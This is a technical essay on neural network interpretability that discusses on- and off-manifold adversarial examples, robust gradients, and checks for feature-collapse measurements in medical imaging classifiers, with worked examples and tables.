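If an input is always zero in the training data, the training loss does not depend on its weight, so the weight keeps its initial value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that these leftover weights are not the main problem in practice, because they become negligible as training converges. In their model, the data form clusters, each displaced by its own small random amount. Training builds these displacements into the weights, where they act as constants on ordinary data but make the network respond to changes in off-manifold directions.

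For two-layer networks, the perturbation needed to cause an error provably shrinks as the gap between $D$ and $d$ grows, while accuracy on ordinary data is unaffected. Storing the same images at a higher resolution, with no added detail, should therefore make a network easier to fool. The proof assumes that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular, so the result may not apply to photographs.

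### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

A new scanner shifts every input in the same direction, but an attacker can choose the direction for each input. In the example, an attacker who can change $x_2$ by 0.2 in either direction can reverse the answer for every input with $x_1$ between −2 and 2, reducing accuracy to about 0.05.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples for real networks also leave the manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, scaling and shear, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked a classifier by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image on the manifold, which was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly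 to the manifold. A rougher test on handwritten characters, with the manifold estimated from 50 nearest neighbours, gave the same result.

Random noise should also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. For a given font, the letters have six free parameters and 784 pixels, so only about 9% of a random change's length lies along the manifold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attacks leave the manifold, but not that they are closer to perpendicular than noise is.

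Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found them by changing an image's latent code instead of its pixels. They used a separate generator for each class so that the correct label would stay the same. These examples were much harder to find and involved recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

As the researchers increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except for networks with adversarial training. Test accuracy therefore helps indicate how vulnerable a network is to on-manifold attacks, but it indicates little about its vulnerability to ordinary ones. The generators approximated the manifolds of clothing pictures and face photographs poorly, so the relationship was less clear for clothing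 and most of the on-manifold examples for faces were unrealistic.

On-manifold errors can reveal a dependency directly. *NatADiff* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images that classifiers get wrong. In plots of image features, these images fell between the clusters for the true class and the wrongly predicted class. The paper links such errors to reliance on an object's context instead of the object itself, a dependency that on-manifold tests can measure.

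Later work also supports the off-manifold account. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on a model linking images and text push its internal representations in directions rarely seen in clean data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined how much of the ambient space a network assigns to each class. Starting from random noise, they followed the network's gradient until the network was over 90% confident of a class, then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard network and images of 3,072 pixel values, the answer was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

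Across 18 networks, the harder a network was to attack, the fewer dimensions its class regions had and the farther they were from random images. Even in the most robust networks, these regions had about 250 dimensions. The two trends are not independent evidence, because images that start as noise and move only a short distance still vary in nearly every direction. The correlation also doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. But the main finding, that standard networks confidently assign classes to vast numbers of images that look like noise, is hard to dispute, and no on-manifold test would include such images.

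### Why robust networks have clear gradients

Adversarial training makes a network's gradient look more like the object in the image. Bordt and colleagues found that it also aligns the gradient better with the tangent space. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains both effects by off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output responds less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.

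Let $u$ be a small random change to the image $x$, with independent normal entries, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be its off-manifold part. The share of the network's response that comes from this part is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(x+u_{\text{off}})-g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(x+u)-g(x))^2\bigr]}\;\to\;\frac{\lVert\nabla g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}=1-t^2$$

as the noise shrinks, where $\nabla g_{\text{off}}$ is the off-manifold part of the gradient and $t$ is the tangent fraction. The limit follows because the response to a small change is approximately $\nabla g\cdot u$, whose expected square is proportional to $\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2$. For the score $x_1+10x_2$, $\rho$ is $100/101$, or 0.99. The tangent fractions that Bordt and colleagues measured for digits give a $\rho$ of about 0.90 before adversarial training and 0.54 after it.

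This theorem restates alignment as robustness, so it doesn't explain why training for robustness should favour the manifold. Most such training treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point to the way it combines with the labels. If the training loss includes a penalty on the gradient's squared length, that penalty splits into

$$\lambda\lVert\nabla g_{\text{on}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\nabla g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2 .$$

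Reducing the first part makes the labels harder to fit, because a classifier has to respond to some differences between real images, whereas reducing the second part does not worsen the fit to the data. In the two-input example, such a penalty would shrink the weight of 10 to zero and leave the network's accuracy at 1.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. As the strength of robust training increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

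Srinivas and colleagues also compared each network's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, which should point along the manifold. The gradient and the score looked most alike at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the networks were accurate and robust off the manifold. On a larger collection of photographs, the resemblance again rose with robustness and then declined. The evidence for the pattern is strong, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces it.

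They also argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies in a smaller set of directions than the tangent space. They call this smaller set the signal manifold, and it leaves out the parts of an image that are unrelated to the label. When they added a letter "A" to images of digits, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller in an ordinary network.

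A clear gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that a network uses the right features. If a hospital uses one scanner mainly for sick patients and that scanner leaves a mark on its images, the mark is related to the label and counts as signal.

Other researchers have begun to rely on robust gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* measures distances between images with adversarially trained networks and cites the off-manifold account as a reason. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers image generation with a robust classifier, because one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy. Both papers apply the idea without testing it further.

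When $\rho$ is close to 0, the ambient and on-manifold gradients nearly agree, which helps in measuring feature dependency. The network then also has little hidden sensitivity to small off-manifold changes. Larger changes need a separate test because the theorem holds only in the limit of small noise.

### Which test to use

On-manifold tests are the right choice for describing how a network treats data like the sample. They are also safer for an auditor who doesn't trust the model's owner, because the owner can alter off-manifold behaviour without affecting any real decision. If inputs may shift or an attacker may change them, the user also needs other tests.

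The ambient gradient alone is a poor warning, because it would flag almost any network trained in the usual way. It also doesn't show which shift will occur. A hospital that is about to replace its scanner can learn more by scanning some patients on both machines and comparing the network's outputs. Testing a network against attackers requires a search for adversarial examples in ambient space. The accuracy measured this way is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack might succeed.

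Once scans from the new machine are available, the hospital can add them to the data and estimate the manifold again. In the two-input example, the combined data contains equal numbers of scans from the two machines, which lie on the parallel lines $x_2=0$ and $x_2=0.2$. The network's accuracy on this data is 0.76. Because $x_2$ now varies, a collapse can reveal that the network uses it. Setting $x_2$ to 0.2 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers accuracy to 0.52, but setting it to 0 raises accuracy to 1. A user who looks only for drops in accuracy would therefore miss this dependence if the baseline were 0.

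## Checking a result before reporting it

Accuracy may drop after a feature collapse because the network uses the feature, because the generative model caused damage, or because a companion feature moved with the target. The table lists nine checks that help separate these causes. They are listed in the order they should be run, since a failure in an early check makes the later ones pointless.

| Check | Fault it can detect | How the fault shows |
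|---|---|---|
| Run the network on reconstructions | The generative model omits details that the network uses | Accuracy falls before any feature has changed |
| Measure the target feature afterwards | The change is incomplete | The values still vary, or differ between classes |
| Measure companion features before and after | Another feature moved with the target | Its changes follow the target's |
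| Collapse random linear features | Any movement along the manifold harms the network | Accuracy falls about as much as for the target |
| Collapse a feature known to be irrelevant | Large, orderly changes harm the network | Accuracy falls about as much as for the target |
| Make the same change in ambient space | The estimated manifold excludes hardly anything | The results and images match the on-manifold ones |
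| Test a network with randomised weights | The score comes from the images or the method | The untrained network gets a similar score |
| Refit the generative model | The result depends on one particular fit | The score changes from fit to fit |
| Test a network with a planted shortcut | The method misses real dependencies or reports absent ones | The score doesn't follow the planted reliance |

### Checks on the changed images

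The network's overall accuracy on reconstructions can hide errors in them, so it helps to check each class separately. Suppose a generative model pulls every scan slightly towards the typical healthy one. The network's accuracy might then fall by 10 percentage points on patients and rise by 10 on healthy people. Its balanced accuracy would stay the same, even though the reconstructions have lost signs of the disease.

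The next check is to measure the target feature on the finished images, using the same formula or software that defined it. In *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, the remaining spread in hippocampal volume was under 2% of the original. A spread that small is reassuring, but the classes can still overshoot the baseline by different amounts. Sorting the collapsed images by their remaining feature value shows whether one class tends to come first.

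Companion features need to be compared image by image, because a change in them may not show up in the average. In the earlier example of two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, collapsing $x_2$ along the plain latent gradient changes $x_1$ by $-0.8x_2$. The increases and decreases cancel, so the average of $x_1$ stays at 0, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6 and its average absolute change is 0.64. Plotting the change in $x_1$ against the change in $x_2$ gives a straight line with a slope of 0.8. A useful table gives each companion's standard deviation before and after the collapse, its average absolute change, and this slope.

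The 2024 paper has no such table for the hippocampi. Collapsing their brightness or aspect ratio barely lowered accuracy, so these two are unlikely to explain the large drop from collapsing volume, though other aspects of shape might.

### How many random features, and of what kind

Random linear features show how much harm a collapse does when the feature has no special meaning. To compare a target with $B$ of them, count the number $c$ whose collapse lowers accuracy at least as much as the target's does, and compute

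$$p=\frac{1+c}{B+1}.$$

The 2024 experiments used ten random features, so $p$ can't go below $1/11$, or about 0.09, however large the target's effect is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for testing explanations statistically, points out that 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05. A user who tests four named features and corrects for this by dividing the threshold by four needs 79 draws.

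Using many test images does not make up for using too few random features. In the head and neck cancer test, Jin and colleagues compared each real feature with a single random one and obtained $p<10^{-3}$ from the distribution of scores over the images. This shows that the difference from that one random feature is reliable, but not how much random features differ among themselves. That variation mattered little for gradient scores, because any pixel noise scores about $1/D$, but accuracy after collapse may vary more from one random feature to the next.

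Even a thousand random features would share the weakness that collapsing them doesn't move the images very far. Suppose the manifold is flat and has five directions, with a variance of 10 along one and 1 along each of the others. Collapsing the images along the high-variance direction moves them by a mean squared distance of 10. A random linear feature mixes all five directions, so if the collapse follows the projected gradient, the mean squared distance is the average variance, $14/5$, or 2.8. The plain latent gradient is weighted towards high-variance directions, which raises the figure to about 5.7 for a linear decoder with standard normal codes, still well below 10.

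The control moves images less than the real test does, so a decoder that does more damage the further it moves an image will do less damage in the control. The remedy is to include a feature that is irrelevant to the task but changes the images as much as the target feature does.

### A false alarm among the ellipses

In the ellipse pictures, vertical position is such a feature. It doesn't affect the label, but moving an ellipse up or down changes most of its pixels. Collapsing vertical position left an accuracy of 0.750, which is 0.036 below the random control of 0.786. Someone relying only on the random control could have reported that the network depends on vertical position.

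The table compares this margin with those of features that Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher count as used. The last column shows each margin divided by the random control's advantage over guessing, to help compare the ellipse and hippocampus tasks, which have two classes, with the nucleus task, which has six.

| Feature | Margin below random control | Share of the control's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
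| Ellipses, vertical position | 0.036 | 13% |
| Nuclei, hue | 0.042 | 12% |
| Nuclei, saturation | 0.056 | 16% |
| Nuclei, size | 0.075 | 21% |
| Hippocampi, volume | 0.286 | 91% |

Hue barely exceeds the false alarm in raw accuracy and falls just below it after the adjustment. Saturation is only a little higher. The evidence for size is stronger, and this comparison doesn't cast doubt on the result for hippocampal volume.

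The margin for hue is about 2.8 times the combined standard deviation of the two accuracies across folds, compared with less than 1.5 times for vertical position, so the evidence for hue looks stronger. But this spread only reflects errors that vary from fold to fold. If the decoder distorts every ellipse that it moves to the middle of the frame, it will probably do so in all five folds, and the error will look like a stable finding.

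The comparison illustrates the problem, but the ellipse margin of 0.036 can't serve as a threshold for nuclei because the two datasets have different images, networks and generative models. If the ellipse network uses vertical position, the drop in accuracy isn't a false alarm. A program can check this by shifting the ellipses exactly. If the exact shifts don't affect accuracy, the generative model caused the drop.

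For the nuclei, a natural choice is the nucleus's angle in the picture, because it depends on how someone placed the tissue on the slide. A user could collapse the angle along the manifold and, separately, rotate the original pictures to the same angle with ordinary software. If accuracy fell more with the manifold method than with simple rotation, the difference would show how large a false alarm to expect from this network and generative model.

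### Changing the manifold, the network and the generator

Repeating the collapse in ambient space shows whether the estimated manifold makes a difference. If the code is nearly as long as the image, for example, the manifold may exclude so little that the two results agree. If the results differ, as they did for hippocampal volume (0.772 in ambient space and 0.530 on the manifold), the comparison doesn't show which is right. The table of companion features helps, because the on-manifold result is more credible if volume changed and the companions didn't.

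**Randomised weights.** In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks have the same problem, and recommends applying each method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In its demonstration, a simple probe used an untrained language model's activations for 300 film-review sentences to predict whether a sentence was positive, and did better than chance.

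This check is useless for accuracy after collapse, because an untrained network's accuracy is already at chance. It matters for measures based on the network's output, such as explained variance. In the hippocampus images, a larger hippocampus means more bright voxels on a black background, which will shift the output of almost any network. Volume might therefore explain much of the variance even when the weights are random. The right baseline for a trained network's score is then the untrained network's score, not zero.

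*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests re-randomising only one block of layers or testing a partly trained network. Both give a closer comparison than an untrained network, which differs from the trained one in almost every respect.

**Refitting the generative model.** The path of a collapse along the plain latent gradient depends on the latent coordinates, which can change with each training run. The user should therefore keep the classifier fixed, train several generative models from different random starts and repeat the measurement with each. Bordt and colleagues repeated their tangent-fraction experiment on digits ten times, with new random seeds for the autoencoder, the generated dataset and the classifier, and Input × Gradient had the largest fraction throughout. Changing all three at once is a good test of whether a ranking is stable, but it can't show how much of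 the variation comes from the autoencoder.

Checking the result with a different type of model is a stronger test than using several variational autoencoders, which may all omit the same detail. The explained-variance method of Jin, Zhu and Fletcher uses a diffusion model on the same collection of brain scans. It measures a different quantity, so agreement between the two methods would support the choice of feature but not the size of the effect.

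**A planted shortcut.** The checks above look for specific faults, but planting a shortcut tests the whole procedure on a network whose dependency is known. Rane and colleagues added the circular border of a microscope lens to a share of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, from 0% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a network on each version. As the border appeared with melanoma more often, the networks relied on it more. Their ICON score for the border, as a share of the total for all concepts at the network's final output, rose from about 0% to 43%.

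In the second test, the network that had never seen the border received images in which the border was correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while a linear probe's score rose to as much as 12%. This test is more important for measuring feature dependency, because a method that passes only the first test may be measuring correlations in the test data rather than what the network uses.

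Anyone using feature collapse can copy this design and calculate the correct answer by precisely removing the border from each image. But a border is large and easy to generate, so a method that works on borders may still fail on hippocampal volume. A closer test is to train a second network on patients and healthy people selected to have the same range of hippocampal volumes, so that volume doesn't help it distinguish the two groups. If collapsing volume still reduces this network's accuracy to near chance, the collapse is probably changing something else.

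### Removing features and retraining

Another family of checks trains a new network on the changed images. Hooker and colleagues proposed the original version, remove-and-retrain, in 2019 to compare attribution methods. It replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest in each image with a fixed value, trains a new network on these images and measures its accuracy. A steep drop in accuracy is supposed to mean that the method found the important pixels. Without retraining, the accuracy might drop only because the network has never seen images altered this way.

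Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that this test depends on pixel coordinates. Suppose two images from different classes differ by $(1,\,2,\,\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is too small to tell them apart. One method returns the attribution $(1,2,0)$, which points almost exactly from one image to the other, and another returns $(2,1,0)$. Either of the first two pixels is enough to distinguish the images, so accuracy drops only after both are removed. The two methods therefore get the same result, although the first is clearly better. Rotating the axes so that the whole difference lies along one of them doesn't change the shape of the data, but it does change the test's result, because accuracy now drops after a single coordinate is removed.

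Their alternative moves each image in the direction of its attribution $v$, which they call the feature, instead of erasing pixels:

1. Subtract a multiple of $v$ from the image $x$.
2. Add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, which brings the image back towards the data manifold.
3. Train a new network on the changed images.
4. Repeat with larger multiples of $v$, and count the images that the new networks have misclassified at least once.

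The diffusion step is needed because $v$ usually has an off-manifold part. Subtracting that part leaves a faint pattern in the image, which the new network can learn to use to recognise the class. The cumulative count is needed because an image can move past the other class and become easy to distinguish again. But the count can only go up, so chance errors accumulate. If each new network misclassified a random 5% of the images, about 40% would count as errors after ten rounds. The scores therefore need to be compared with those of a random vector, which Park and colleagues include.

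The first test of the method used artificial data with 64 dimensions and two classes, where the gradient is known to point from one class to the other. As more noise was mixed into the gradient, the method measured a smaller loss of information, as it should. Two pixel-based tests gave the same result at every noise level.

They then used three tables of data and simple models whose important columns are known. For each table, they correlated the drop in performance with six measures of an attribution's correctness. All 18 correlations were positive for their method, ranging from 0.15 to 1.00, and negative for remove-and-retrain, though each correlation rests on only a handful of attribution methods.

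On images of digits and clothing, the pixel-based tests ranked every attribution method below random vectors. The geometric version separated the methods, but only with the diffusion step. Without that step, every method again scored worse than random, and the gradients of the retrained networks showed grid-like patterns, which suggests that the networks were using traces of the subtracted vectors. This is some of the best evidence that keeping changes on the manifold matters. The diffusion step took three to four minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Park and colleagues warn that the step may fail to remove smooth off-manifold patterns.

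The ranking of attribution methods is less convincing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best in the geometric test, but when Bordt and colleagues applied the pixel-based test to their digits, Input × Gradient did best among the explanation methods. One reason may be that the geometric test treats every attribution as a direction, although some attributions list how much each feature contributes to the output. For a model that outputs $x_1+x_2$, the gradient at $(3,-1)$ is $(1,1)$, and Input × Gradient gives $(3,-1)$, which correctly lists the contributions to the output of 2. But moving the input one unit against $(3,-1)$ lowers the output by only 0.63, compared with 1.41 for moving it one unit against the gradient.

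### What retraining measures

A more basic problem with retraining as a check on feature dependency is that it discards the network under study and measures how much information about the label remains in the data. The geometric version has the same problem.

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ each equal the label, which is 1 or −1, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The original network uses only $a$, so its accuracy is 0.841. If we remove $a$ and retrain, the new network uses $b$ and reaches 0.977. If we remove $b$ and retrain, the new network has to use $a$ and reaches 0.841. This test therefore gives a better score to an explanation based on $b$, which the original network ignores. Collapsing the features one at a time without retraining gives the right answer, because collapsing $a$ lowers the original network's accuracy to 0.5, while collapsing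 $b$ doesn't change it.

Bordt and colleagues found a real example of this when they ranked the pixels in their digits by how far each one lies in the tangent space, without using any classifier. In the remove-and-retrain test, this ranking beat every explanation method they tried. It contains no information about the network, so it can't be the best explanation of it. A high score on the test must therefore reflect something else, most likely how well a ranking identifies where the digits vary.

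Retraining is still a good way to check whether a collapse is complete. Only aspect ratio separates the two classes of ellipses, so a new network trained on ellipses collapsed to the same aspect ratio should do no better than guessing on new ones. If it does better, the collapsed images still contain some trace of their original aspect ratio. This test is harder to interpret with brain scans, because the new network may do better by using another sign of Alzheimer's disease.

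### A model report

The result of a collapse varies both with the patients in the test set and with the generative model, so a single standard deviation can't describe its uncertainty. Five folds with five refitted generative models each give 25 accuracies, but these aren't independent, because the five from one fold share a classifier and a set of test patients. It's better to report the spread between generative models within a fold separately from the spread between the folds' averages. If the spread between generative models is large, testing more patients won't reduce the uncertainty much.

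*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state what a result covers and which alternative explanations remain. The table gives both for the 2024 measurement of hippocampal volume, and its last column lists what a full report would add.

| Item | Published result | To add |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a network that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people depend on hippocampal volume? | |
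| Data | Images of the hippocampi alone, from 925 people | Whole-brain scans, if the claim is to cover them |
| Feature | Volume, as a differentiable function of the image | The formula |
| Manifold | Variational autoencoder | Code length, and accuracy on reconstructions for each class |
| Change | Every image moved to the mean volume along the latent gradient | Step size, number of images that failed to reach the mean, and results for other baselines |
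| Held fixed | No named feature | Companion features before and after |
| Effect | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.816 on reconstructions to 0.530, a loss of 91% of the advantage over guessing | Share of answers that changed in each class |
| Controls | Remaining spread under 2%; accuracy 0.816 with random linear features collapsed and 0.772 with volume collapsed in ambient space | An irrelevant feature, such as position in the frame; a network trained on groups with matching volumes; for output-based scores, a network with random weights |
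| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 0.027 over five folds | Spread over refitted generative models |
| Supported claim | On these images, the network depends on hippocampal volume or on something that changed with it | Which of the two, once the companion features are known |
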